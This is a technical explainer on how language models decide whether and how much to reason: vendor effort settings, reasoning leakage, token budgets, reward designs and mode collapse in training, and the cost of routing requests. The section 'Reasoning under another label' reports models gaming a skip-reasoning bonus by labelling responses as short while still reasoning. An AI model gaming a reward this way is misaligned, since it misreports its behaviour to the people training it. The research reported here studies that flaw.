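OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, also reject requests that set the effort to "none". This rule can change between versions, as it did between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's models also differ. According to the company's *migration guide*, developers can turn thinking off in Claude Opus 5 at high effort or below, but Claude Fable 5 returns an error if they try this at any effort level.

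For Claude Fable 5.2, the "No" in the table means the model can always think before answering, though it can still answer without thinking.

Defaults also differ within a company. Anthropic's default effort is high for most models but medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. At medium, a model may skip thinking for simple queries. A default can also change for users who haven't set a level, as happened in Claude Code in 2026. Setting the level explicitly avoids this.

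Developers sometimes have to turn reasoning off to use tools. In Chat Completions, OpenAI's older developer interface, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can call functions only if the effort is "none". A developer who wants both reasoning and tools has to use the newer Responses interface. This resembles the hosting service that turns thinking off when a request asks for JSON, except that here the developer has to choose the setting and can see it.

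### Phrases that ask for more or less thinking

Anthropic recommends choosing an effort level first and changing the prompt only if the model still thinks too often or too rarely. For more thinking on every request, it suggests adding to the system prompt: "This task involves multistep reasoning. Think carefully before responding." For a single message, it suggests "Please think hard before responding." An agent's software could add this phrase to planning steps and leave it out of routine ones.

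Adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a message can reduce thinking for that message. A longer version for the system prompt is an instruction to think only when it will meaningfully improve the answer, and to respond directly when in doubt. The short phrase doesn't work reliably on Claude Haiku 5.5, where Anthropic recommends changing the effort level for that message instead. Small differences in wording can matter on other models too. Anthropic advises running a sample of real requests with and without the phrase, then comparing how often thinking blocks appear, response time, token use and answer quality.

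OpenAI's GPT-6 models let a developer raise or lower the effort partway through a conversation, and the new level applies until the developer changes it again. For users who dislike waiting, OpenAI suggests asking for a short preamble before the model reasons further. In the preamble, the model should say what it is about to do and leave out the conclusion. If it includes the conclusion, it answers before it has finished reasoning, as it does when a JSON schema puts the answer field first.

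### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Turning thinking off can move the reasoning into the visible answer. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this reasoning leakage. In one of its examples, Qwen3-8B had to find a length in a geometry problem. With thinking off, it left the thinking block empty, wrote a solution that included "Wait", and gave the wrong answer, 51. With thinking on, it gave the right answer, 113. The wrong response contained written reasoning, so it was not a direct answer even though the setting requested one.

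The researchers measured leakage by answer length and the number of words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". They compared Qwen3-4B with thinking off to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average tokens | Qwen3-4B with thinking off, average tokens | Qwen3-4B, reflective words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 703 | 1,583 | 0.04 |
| AIME 2024 | 1,729 | 12,506 | 0.17 |
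| GPQA | 775 | 2,679 | 0.05 |

Length is the stronger evidence, because an average of 0.04 means at most one answer in 25 contained a reflective word. The amounts are uncertain, however, because elsewhere in the paper the same Qwen3-4B model averages 4,636 tokens and 2.54 reflective words on AIME 2024. The two models also had different training, so leakage may not account for the whole difference in length.

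To check the word count, Wang and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, judge whether answers contained no reasoning, implicit reasoning or explicit reasoning. They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on three benchmarks. GPT-OSS-20B labeled 92–100% of the answers that the count flagged with thinking off as implicit reasoning, and 94–100% of the thinking-mode answers with high counts as explicit reasoning. It consistently labeled answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which used no reflective words, as containing no reasoning.

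The answers to mathematics problems in that last result averaged 703 tokens, far longer than a final answer alone, so they almost certainly include worked steps. Both the count and the judge seem to detect hesitation and self-correction, so they can show that a response contains this kind of reasoning but can't show that it is a direct answer. A tester who needs direct answers has to restrict the format or length, as Kurtulush did by cutting replies off after 32 or 64 tokens.

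Wang and colleagues' remedy is to separate the modes inside the network. Each layer has two copies of its second stage, which processes each position separately, and the user's tag selects one copy for the whole response. The model stores about 1.67 times as many parameters, but each token takes no more computation than before. The table compares this model with an ordinary network trained for both modes, on AIME 2024 with thinking off. Both started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

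| | Ordinary network | Two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 35.3 | 44.7 |
| Average tokens | 8,665 | 4,101 |
| Reflective words per answer | 6.01 | 0.35 |

On MATH500, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. Even the improved model wrote over 4,000 tokens, or several pages, per AIME problem.

Test prompts can also encourage a model to reason in its visible answer when thinking mode is off. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a mathematics prompt that asks the model to reason step by step and mentions no exception for Non-think mode. Benchmark scores labelled "non-thinking" are therefore a poor guide to how a model will do when a program accepts only a number. They are more useful to someone who wants to avoid a long thinking block but would let the model explain its answer.

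### Short solutions instead of long thinking

The widely cited *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show that reasoning models can do without reasoning. It tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to write long reasoning. Its NoThinking method started each response with a thinking block that held only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then wrote the rest of the response.

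NoThinking used between a fifth and half as many tokens as normal thinking. It was about as accurate on two benchmarks of formal proofs, but a single NoThinking response was less accurate on the other five benchmarks, which covered mathematics and programming.

The researchers then gave both methods similar token budgets by limiting normal thinking to slightly less than NoThinking's average length. When a response reached its limit, the software closed any open thinking block and added "Final Answer:" to force an answer. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal thinking 28.9%. With around 3,500 tokens, a single response was more accurate with normal thinking.

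NoThinking did better when the model could try each problem several times. The researchers measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is right. If c of n sampled responses to a problem are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 2 correct responses out of 10, a single response has a 20% chance of being right, but the chance that three responses include a correct one is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. With similar budgets and more than one attempt, NoThinking had the higher pass@k.

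A high pass@k helps only if something can pick out the right response. For formal proofs, Lean can do this by checking each proof. On the proof benchmark MiniF2F, NoThinking with several samples scored 36.4%, compared with 34.8% for a single response with full thinking. Together, the NoThinking samples used about a quarter as many tokens as the single response.

Ordinary mathematics answers have no such checker, so Ma and colleagues ranked the responses by the model's confidence. They measured this by how far its probabilities for each next token were from being spread evenly over the vocabulary. With N responses, the one ranked r received

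(N − r + 1)^0.5

votes, and the answer with the most votes in total won. Suppose the most confident of four responses gives 12, the next two give 25 and the last gives 30. The four votes are 2, 1.73, 1.41 and 1, so 25 wins with 3.14.

Voting worked better than picking the most confident response. On AIME 2024, with a limit of 3,500 tokens per response, NoThinking scored 20.0% using the single most confident response, 46.7% with a simple majority vote and 50.0% with a confidence-weighted vote. Normal thinking scored 46.7% with the same limit and weighted vote. AIME has 30 problems a year, so NoThinking's lead over normal thinking was one problem.

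On OlympiadBench, a set of harder mathematics problems, NoThinking with voting scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for one response with unlimited thinking. The wait, measured in tokens of the longest response, was one-ninth as long. This helps users who can run many requests at once, but every sample costs money. The saving in total tokens applies to the formal proofs, where Lean selects the answer.

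The final solutions still contained written reasoning. One problem concerned numbers x and y for which the logarithm of y^x to base x and the logarithm of x^(4y) to base y both equal 10. The prompt asked for the answer "directly without any thinking process". The model nevertheless rewrote the two equations as

log_x(y) = 10/x and log_y(x) = 5/(2y)

It then used the reciprocal relationship between these logarithms to get 10/x = 2y/5, so xy = 25. This response took 373 tokens, and the one with normal thinking took 6,099. The longer response also reached xy = 25 fairly early, then used thousands of tokens to check it and to estimate x and y, which the problem didn't ask for.

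The experiment therefore compares short written reasoning with long written reasoning. With the smallest budgets, it compares a short solution that the model usually finished with a long one that the software interrupted. The experiment is good evidence that models often write more than a problem needs, but it did not test answering with a bare number. On LiveCodeBench, the empty block hardly shortened the responses, and normal thinking did better even with a small budget. *AdaptThink* (2025) found that an empty block worked as well as or better than thinking on simpler mathematics problems, and that thinking helped notably only on hard ones.

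### Reasoning that stops halfway

A developer can also interrupt long reasoning if it is too expensive. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes software that does this once thinking reaches a chosen length. The software inserts a statement that time is limited and the model must answer now, then closes the thinking block. According to the report, Qwen3 can answer from incomplete reasoning without explicit training for it, apparently because it learned to answer both with and without thinking.

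*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) found that interrupted reasoning can be worse than none. The study tested four models on mathematics problems, using system prompts that asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning, reasoning in code, reasoning in comments, a mixture, or an answer alone. It measured how many tokens each model normally used with each prompt, then limited the model to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number.

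With half its usual tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of the problems when reasoning step by step and 53% when told to give only the answer. With 30% of its usual tokens, it solved 7% and 47%. At the tightest limit, Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% when its reasoning was interrupted and 67% when it didn't reason at all. Grok 4.1 was the exception, still scoring 83% when reasoning step by step with a tenth of its usual tokens.

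Su and colleagues suggest that the unresolved steps in an unfinished chain of reasoning mislead the model. A simpler explanation is that a response cut off in the middle of a calculation contains no answer and counts as wrong, whether or not the reasoning was misleading, since the paper describes no step that makes the model answer when it reaches the limit. The same explanation applies to the finding that accuracy falls less when reasoning in code is cut short. With 30% of its usual tokens, Gemini scored 43% when it reasoned in code and 0% when it reasoned in comments. The researchers got the answers to the code problems by running the programs, and an unfinished program usually doesn't run, so most of the correct answers probably came from programs short enough to fit within the limit.

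The answer-only results are also hard to interpret. If a response is only a number, removing 70% of its tokens should destroy it, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 still got 47% right. Either its responses contained other text or the limits worked differently from the description. The percentages fit a test of about 30 problems, where 53% and 17% would be 16 and 5 correct answers. The gap between those two scores is probably too large to be due to chance, but the study doesn't establish what caused it.

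Ma and colleagues' budget test is better evidence on this point because the software made the model answer when it reached the limit. When tokens were scarce, short, complete solutions also did better than long, interrupted ones. This gives developers who want cheaper responses a reason to lower the effort level or ask for a brief solution, and to leave the cap well above the usual length. If responses still hit the cap, Anthropic suggests raising it if the reasoning was needed and lowering the effort if the model was overthinking.

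## How training makes models skip reasoning

A model can skip its reasoning even when nobody has turned thinking off or limited it. In 2025 DeepSeek added a warning about this to the instructions for its R1 models. For certain queries, the models tended to produce an empty thinking block, which could lower their performance. The company recommended forcing every response to begin with the marker that opens the block, followed by a line break.

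The line break may matter as much as the marker. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, point out that some models have separate tokens for a single and a double line break. An empty reasoning block starts with the double break, and a block that contains reasoning starts with the single one. Once the software has written the single break, the model has passed the point where it would have left the block empty.

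DeepSeek gave no cause or measurements for this behaviour. Other researchers have since produced it, on purpose or by accident. Their results show possible causes but do not establish the cause in R1.

### Examples in two styles

The simplest way to teach a model to skip reasoning is to train it on responses that contain none. Developers do this deliberately when they want a model to choose whether to reason. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026), for example, starts by training a model on a mixture of long reasoning and short direct answers, both written by stronger models.

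Kim and colleagues measured the effect of such a mixture on Qwen3-8B. They had the model solve mathematics problems with thinking on and off, then trained it on about 20,000 correct responses of each kind. When the trained model could choose whether to reason, it did so in 57% of its attempts at three mathematics benchmarks, and its average accuracy was 63.8%. The original model scored 78.6% with thinking always on, and the trained model scored 78.1% when forced to think. The trained model could still solve the problems by reasoning but often skipped it, so mixed examples are a demonstrated cause of false-short errors.

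The model had learned both styles but apparently not when to use each. On AIME 2024, the original scored 74.4% when it always reasoned and 25.4% when it never did. The trained model reasoned in 59.2% of its attempts. If it had chosen at random at that rate, its expected score would have been

0.592 × 74.4 + 0.408 × 25.4 ≈ 54.4%

and it actually scored 54.0%. The same calculation comes within half a point of the actual score on the other two benchmarks. This makes sense, because the researchers drew the two sets of examples separately and nothing in them marked which problems needed reasoning.

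Outside mathematics, the trained model did worse when it could choose whether to think than when it was forced either way. Its average score on a programming benchmark and GPQA was 30.7% when it could choose, 34.0% when forced not to think, and 52.0% when forced to think. It may have skipped reasoning on the wrong questions, or some of its responses may have been malformed.

Choosing the examples by difficulty helps only partly. As a comparison for its own method, *AdaptThink* trained two models on solutions with reasoning for problems where reasoning was more accurate, and on solutions without reasoning for the rest. The 7-billion-parameter model then skipped its thinking block on about two-thirds of the problems in GSM8K and MATH500 and on 10% of those in AIME 2024, so it skipped more often on easier problems, but it still lost 3.7 points of accuracy on average. The 1.5-billion-parameter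 model skipped more often on AIME (21.0%) than on the grade-school problems of GSM8K (8.8%).

### Weak cues in the first few tokens

If the training examples do not show why one problem gets long reasoning and another a short solution, a model may choose between them based on something irrelevant. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, call the point where the model must choose a fork in the road. They trained small models on grade-school problems, with half the solutions in words and half in Python. The models increasingly favored one kind of solution for a given problem when each training problem came with only one kind, but their preferences stayed balanced when each came with both. The overall proportions were the same, so the difference came from how the solutions were distributed across problems.

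The researchers then looked at models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. These models' training data also mixed R1's responses, which go back over earlier steps, with DeepSeek-V3's, which work straight through a problem. The first word of the reasoning determined which style the model used. When a response began with "Okay" or "Alright", the model wrote much more, checked its work and did better on mathematics benchmarks. When it began with "To" or "Let", the reasoning could be far shorter and less accurate, even for the same question.

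By default, the models often began in the wrong style. One test used arithmetic in unfamiliar number systems, such as 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12 (one seven and two ones) instead of the familiar 9. The models mostly worked straight through such questions, and forcing them to begin with a word like "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%. On questions about capital cities, they normally wrote long reasoning but did better when they began with "To". According to Nguyen and colleagues, the choice of style was related to irrelevant features of the wording, not to the structure of the problem.

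This experiment compares short reasoning with long reasoning, so it doesn't show that a first word can make a model answer with no reasoning. It does suggest an easy test for anyone who runs an open-weight model and can write the start of its response. If changing the first word substantially changes the answers, the model's usual choice of how much to reason is not reliable.

### When a reward makes skipping pay

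Reinforcement learning can teach a model to skip reasoning without any examples of when to do it. A simple reward takes a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as 0, and subtracts a small charge for each token:

reward = correctness − λ × length

If p is the chance of a correct answer and L the average length, skipping pays when

λ × (L with reasoning − L without) > p with reasoning − p without

The left side is the penalty avoided by using fewer tokens, and the right side is the loss of accuracy. The table applies this comparison to measurements from *AdaptThink* for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, assuming a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens.

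| Test | With reasoning | Without | Reward with reasoning | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.0%, 978 tokens | 69.8%, 280 tokens | 0.790 − 0.020 = 0.770 | 0.698 − 0.006 = 0.692 |
| MATH500 | 80.6%, 4,887 tokens | 67.2%, 658 tokens | 0.806 − 0.098 = 0.708 | 0.672 − 0.013 = 0.659 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4%, 12,073 tokens | 14.0%, 2,190 tokens | 0.294 − 0.241 = 0.053 | 0.140 − 0.044 = 0.096 |

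With this per-token penalty, reasoning yields a higher reward than skipping it on the two easier tests, but a lower one on AIME, the hardest. Reasoning doubles the model's accuracy on AIME, but it uses so many tokens that the penalty outweighs the gain. A flat per-token penalty can therefore discourage reasoning where it helps most. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, reasoning on AIME yields about 0.294 × (1 − 0.241) = 0.223, which is more than the 0.140 × (1 − 0.044) = 0.134 from skipping it.

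A length penalty may only shorten the reasoning, not eliminate it. *AdaptThink* compares several methods that reward shorter responses. One of them cut the same model's average response on MATH500 from 4,887 tokens to 3,007 and raised its accuracy from 80.6% to 85.0%. None of the methods produced an empty thinking block. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model sometimes does, and this model never skipped its thinking block before training, so there were no such responses to reward.

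*AdaptThink* gets around this by making half of the responses in training skip the reasoning block. It then adds a bonus, δ, to the reward for every response that skips. Skipping gives a higher average reward roughly when it lowers accuracy by less than δ. With δ = 0.05, the model should skip reasoning on a problem that it gets right 94% of the time with reasoning and 91% without, but should reason if its accuracy without reasoning is only 70%. Wrong answers also get the bonus, so on a problem that the model always fails, the reward is 0.05 for skipping and zero for reasoning. Raising δ from 0 to 0.1 increased the share of AIME problems on which the model skipped reasoning from 0.2% to 83.5%. Its average response length on AIME fell from 9,279 tokens to 5,301, and its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 26.7%.

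Other designs reward only correct answers for being short. In Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, a correct short response earns 1, a correct long one earns 1 − γ, and any wrong answer costs 1. Working out the averages, the short response pays when

p short > (1 − γ/2) × p long

With γ = 0.2, for example, a model that is right 90% of the time with long reasoning should answer briefly if its brief answers would be right more than 81% of the time. If the model has no chance of being right in either mode, both get the same reward, so the reward doesn't encourage it to skip long reasoning on problems it can't solve.

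In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) let a model choose among three modes. A correct answer after 256 tokens earns a reward of 1.25 in the quickest mode and 1.00 in the longest, and a wrong answer earns nothing. If long reasoning is right 90% of the time, the quick mode has a higher expected reward whenever it is right more than 0.90 ÷ 1.25 = 72% of the time. A model that maximizes this reward would therefore accept up to 18 extra wrong answers per hundred such problems. In the experiment, accuracy on MATH500 fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%, while the average response became 41% shorter.

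Under all of these rewards, a model can gain more from skipping reasoning than it loses from the errors this causes. A developer may accept that trade-off, while a user who needs one particular answer to be right may not. OpenAI and Anthropic disclose little about how they train models to decide whether to reason, so we can't tell which of these designs theirs resemble.

Human raters who prefer short replies could plausibly also lead models to skip reasoning, though this hasn't been demonstrated. The effect is more likely in models that write their steps in the reply itself. If raters see only the final answer, their preference doesn't directly penalize a hidden thinking block.

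### How a model ends up always or never reasoning

A reward that favours the right choice on each problem can still produce a model that makes the same choice on all of them. Researchers call this mode collapse. Most of these studies use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which samples several responses to a question and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

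Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Training makes the tokens in above-average responses more likely and those in below-average responses less likely.

Suppose skipping reasoning has a slight average advantage across the training problems, and each update multiplies the odds of skipping by 1.1. A model that starts at even odds reaches 117 to 1 after 50 updates. If the software samples a group of eight responses to each question, about 93% of the groups then contain no reasoned response. Those groups provide no evidence that reasoning would have worked better. A bonus for reasoning or skipping can't correct the imbalance in them either, because all eight responses receive the same bonus, and subtracting the group's average reward cancels it.

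Fang and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write both long and short responses, each starting with a token marking the mode. When they then trained it with ordinary GRPO, the number of long responses dropped below 10 within 120 updates, and the model gave short responses to easy and hard problems alike.

They trace the collapse to averaging over tokens. Their version of GRPO divides each token's influence on the update by the length of its response. After the first stage of training, long responses to MATH-500 problems averaged about 6,200 tokens and short ones about 1,000, so the token that chose a short response had about six times as much influence as the one that chose a long response. Giving the choice its own fixed weight prevented the collapse. The share of long responses then rose at first, because they were more accurate, and fell later as the short ones improved.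 A much larger weight made the model settle its choices before training had improved its short answers.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, report the same kind of collapse in a model that answers questions about images of documents. With ordinary GRPO it soon stopped reasoning altogether. Their remedy is to reward uncertainty about the choice early in training and certainty later. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

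H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of reasoning. H is 1 when the two modes are equally likely and about 0.47 when one has a 90% chance. The reward also depends on which mode gave more correct answers. If both do badly, it steers the model towards reasoning, unlike the bonus in *AdaptThink*, and if both do about equally well it steers the model towards skipping.

In one experiment from that study, the researchers rewarded certainty from the start, and the model never reasoned. It scored 87.8% on ChartQA, a set of mostly simple questions about charts, and 18.7% on the harder OCR-Reasoning. With the gradual schedule, the model reasoned on 24.3% of ChartQA questions and scored 89.1%, and it reasoned on 61.9% of OCR-Reasoning questions and scored 26.5%. The model that never reasoned scored only 1.3 points lower on ChartQA but 7.8 points lower on OCR-Reasoning, so a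 developer who tests only easy questions could fail to notice that a model never reasons.

A model can also collapse into always reasoning. In *AdaptThink*, ordinary GRPO never taught the model to skip reasoning because the model never produced a response without it. Kassenaar and colleagues got collapses in both directions on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Without a bonus for short responses, the model always chose the long mode, and with too large a bonus it always chose the short one. Every version collapsed within 30 to 50 updates. The model couldn't learn from this task when to reason longer, because correct solutions took only about 300 tokens and extra reasoning didn't fix the failures. Their later three-mode model kept using all its modes on MATH, where problems vary more in difficulty. Strict token limits on the two shorter modes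 and a correction that favoured underused modes also helped.

### What the trained models gain and lose

The table shows three methods for teaching a model to choose whether to reason, each compared with the same model reasoning every time. *AdaptThink* and *Thinkless* used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, but their baseline scores differ because they tested it under different conditions. The results for Root-token Policy Optimization, Kim and colleagues' method, are for Qwen3-8B.

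| Method | Test | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens | Problems with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdaptThink* | MATH500 | 80.6 → 82.0 | 4,887 → 1,782 | 23.2 |
| *AdaptThink* | AIME 2024 | 29.4 → 31.0 | 12,073 → 6,679 | 59.6 |
| *Thinkless* | MATH500 | 86.1 → 81.8 | 5,675 → 2,555 | 51.6 |
| *Thinkless* | AIME 2024 | 28.0 → 27.3 | 18,063 → 7,099 | 100 |
| Root-token Policy Optimization | MATH500 | 96.6 → 90.5 | 4,777 → 2,794 | 25.0 |
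| Root-token Policy Optimization | AIME 2024 | 74.4 → 52.9 | 14,184 → 12,784 | 56.4 |

*AdaptThink* has the best balance of accuracy and token savings here, but its gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the model chose well when to skip reasoning. Training on 40,000 mathematics problems could also have made its solutions better. On MATH500, the length penalty mentioned earlier raised accuracy more without teaching the model to skip reasoning, though it saved fewer tokens.

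*AdaThinking-E* tests its model on questions about documents, so its results can't go in the same table. On OCR-Reasoning, the model scored 21.7% when it never reasoned, 26.1% when it always did, and 26.5% when it could choose. It used 88 fewer tokens per question when it could choose than when it always reasoned.

Root-token Policy Optimization starts from a model trained on mixed examples and then adjusts only the first token after the marker that opens the thinking block. Kim and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2% of the computation that *AdaptThink* needs, but the results are weaker. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B scored about 3 points more than it would have by reasoning on a random quarter of the problems. On AIME 2024, it scored 52.9%, and choosing which problems to reason on at random would have given 53.0%. A smaller model, Exaone4-1.2B, reasoned slightly less often on AIME 2024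 (21.9%) than on the easier MATH500 (25.5%), and its AIME score fell from 54.0% to 33.8%.

Kim and colleagues also count the errors that come from choosing wrongly whether to reason. One of their examples asks how many distinct arrangements the letters of MISSISSIPPI have. The model answered directly with 11!, the number of ways to arrange 11 different letters. With reasoning, it also divided by the arrangements of the repeated letters, 4! × 4! × 2!, and got the correct answer, 34,650. The opposite error occurs when a model reasons its way to a wrong answer on a question it would have answered correctly without reasoning. Asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10, the model correctly gave 55 when it answered directly, but when it reasoned, it mistakenly used the formula for a sum of squares.

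The counts come from the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 500 problems of MATH500. The researchers varied how readily it answered directly.

| Direct answers | Overall accuracy (%) | Reported false-short errors | Reported opposite errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 83.8 | 4 | 77 |
| 155 | 82.2 | 16 | 73 |

These counts are best treated as upper limits because they equal the total number of wrong answers in each mode, as if the other mode would have corrected every one. The study therefore reports no problems that both modes got wrong, which is hard to believe for a model that misses about a third of MATH500 without reasoning. The 73 to 77 opposite errors in particular must include many problems that were too hard for the model in either mode. The limit on false-short errors still shows that at most 16 of the 155 direct answers, or about 10%, were wrong because the model skipped reasoning.

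### Reasoning under another label

A reward for skipping can also teach a model to label its response as short and then reason anyway. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) found this in a model from another project, AutoThink, after its first stage of training. On AIME 2024, responses marked as non-thinking averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for those marked as thinking. The software based the reward on the start of the response, so the model could get the bonus and still reason. Kassenaar and colleagues had the same problem on Countdown, where "short" responses were as long as "long" ones, at about 1,000 tokens, so they later marked an answer wrong if it came after its mode's token limit.

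Training can restore reasoning even without a bonus to exploit. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that models trained with thinking off moved back towards the thinking style. Among responses to the same question, the ones that training reinforced looked more like thinking than the ones it penalized. A single update based on these rewards moved the model slightly towards that style. The paper presents this as a possible cause, and it fits with the fact that reasoning tends to produce more correct answers.

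Lai and Nissim (2026), in *TACLer*, offer a way to limit the effect. They trained one model only without a thinking block and another both with and without one. With thinking off after the first stage, the first model averaged 2,325 tokens on MATH500 and scored 84.0%, while the second averaged 1,472 tokens and scored 82.0%. The first model apparently compensated for the missing thinking block by writing longer answers.

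A response without a thinking block may still contain worked steps, as in the earlier tests with thinking off, so the percentages of "skipped" reasoning in this research don't measure how often models answer directly.

### Reasoning that shrinks on harder puzzles

Models also sometimes reason less when a problem gets harder. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which set off a long dispute. They tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty they could increase step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the model must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks.

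The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, until they neared the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, although they were well below their token limits. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers took it as a sign of a basic limit on how these models reason.

Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the AI model Claude Opus as an author, objected that the test included impossible tasks. A full list of moves for 15 disks has 32,767 entries, too many to fit in a response. Some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution, because six or more pairs of characters can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, but the original study counted every attempt at them as a failure. In a small test, the models did well when Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves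 for 15 disks instead of the moves themselves.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then repeated parts of the study in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and their results support both sides. On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model they tested succeeded with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still failed at around eight disks, even when the researchers let it solve the puzzle in stages. Eight disks take only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at about ten tokens a move, so output limits can't explain that failure.

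The replies deal mainly with accuracy and only partly explain why the reasoning shrank. A model may stop early after finding that a puzzle has no solution or that the list of moves would be too long. On puzzles that are solvable and short enough to write out, training is another plausible cause. If training applies a fixed penalty per token, a model that fails however long it reasons gets the highest reward by stopping quickly. The AIME row in the reward table shows that stopping quickly can get the highest reward even when reasoning still helps. Nobody outside the companies knows whether their models' training included such a penalty.

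Training can still leave a model reasoning more often on harder problems, as *AdaptThink* and the three-mode model of Kassenaar and colleagues both did on MATH500. Both models were trained on mathematics, however, and a model may be worse at judging the difficulty of unfamiliar kinds of problems.

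## Deciding for each request whether the model should reason

A customer-service assistant may get a question about opening hours, then one about which of three refund rules applies to an order. Reasoning adds nothing to the first answer but may be essential to the second. The operator can have the model reason on every request or on none, let the model choose, use a router to decide, or have the model answer directly and reason only when its confidence is low.

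Always reasoning is simple and usually the most accurate of these options, but it costs the most and delays every response. Never reasoning is fast and cheap, and it suits workloads that gain little from written steps. Letting the model choose needs no extra component, but how well it chooses depends on its training. A developer can adjust or replace a router without changing the model, but most routers have to classify a request before the model has answered it. Answering directly first provides an answer to check, but some of those answers will be discarded.

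### A thousand requests

Suppose that 1,000 requests to an imaginary assistant divide as follows.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Right either way | 760 |
| Right only with reasoning | 140 |
| Right only with a direct answer | 40 |
| Wrong either way | 60 |

A model that always answers directly gets 760 + 40 = 800 requests right, or 80%. If it always reasons first, it gets 760 + 140 = 900 right, or 90%. With a perfect choice for each request, it gets 940 right, or 94%, and needs to reason on only 140 requests.

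A chooser should at least beat choosing at random. Reasoning on a random half of the requests would, on average, fix 70 of the 140 wrong answers that reasoning can fix and spoil 20 of the 40 right answers that it can spoil, for an accuracy of 85%. A chooser that also reasons on 500 requests, including 90 of the 140 and 10 of the 40, gets 760 + 90 + 30 = 880 right, or 88%. Of its 8-point lead over direct answers, 5 points come from reasoning half the time and only 3 from choosing well. It still makes 50 false-short errors, where it answers directly but reasoning would have fixed the answer.

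Whether 88% with half the reasoning is better than 90% with all of it depends on prices. Ignoring the cost of the direct answers,

total cost = wrong answers × price of an error + reasoning runs × price of a run

The table assumes that a reasoning run costs 2 cents and gives the total for all 1,000 requests.

| Policy | Error costs $0.05 | Error costs $0.25 | Error costs $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
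| Never reason | $10.00 | $50.00 | $400.00 |
| Chooser that reasons on 500 | $16.00 | $40.00 | $250.00 |
| Always reason | $25.00 | $45.00 | $220.00 |
| Perfect chooser | $5.80 | $17.80 | $122.80 |

Switching from never reasoning to the imperfect chooser avoids 80 errors and adds 500 reasoning runs, so it is worthwhile if an error costs more than 6.25 times as much as a run. Switching from the chooser to always reasoning avoids only 20 more errors and adds another 500 runs, so it is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 25 times as much as a run. An error in sorting newsletters probably costs less than 6.25 runs, while an error in checking a drug dose probably costs far more than 25. The cost of a run should include the cost of waiting as well as the tokens.

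A developer can estimate the four groups by running a labelled sample of real requests with and without reasoning. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. With 200 requests in the same proportions, reasoning would fix 28 answers and spoil 8, raising accuracy by 10 percentage points with a margin of error of about 6 points.

### Letting the model or a router choose

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these options in *HRBench*, using six models and five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. To let a model choose, they gave it a system prompt to reason thoroughly on complex problems and little or not at all on simple ones. Their router was the same model, which first labelled the problem's difficulty in a separate call. In another option, the model began with thinking off and switched to reasoning when its next-token probabilities became too evenly spread.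 The table shows average accuracy for five of the models, with the average number of output tokens in brackets.

| Arrangement | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-20B | Seed-OSS-36B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always think | 40.9% (16.4k) | 36.4% (19.7k) | 51.5% (13.5k) | 67.4% (3.2k) | 73.9% (8.9k) |
| Thinking off or minimal | 42.4% (5.5k) | 24.5% (0.8k) | 27.0% (0.9k) | 63.7% (1.7k) | 72.3% (2.4k) |
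| Model chooses | 47.6% (12.4k) | 32.9% (4.0k) | 46.3% (8.2k) | 74.7% (3.3k) | 80.8% (7.4k) |
| Router | 44.1% (14.3k) | 29.2% (9.1k) | 39.2% (7.4k) | 68.9% (2.7k) | 77.8% (7.4k) |
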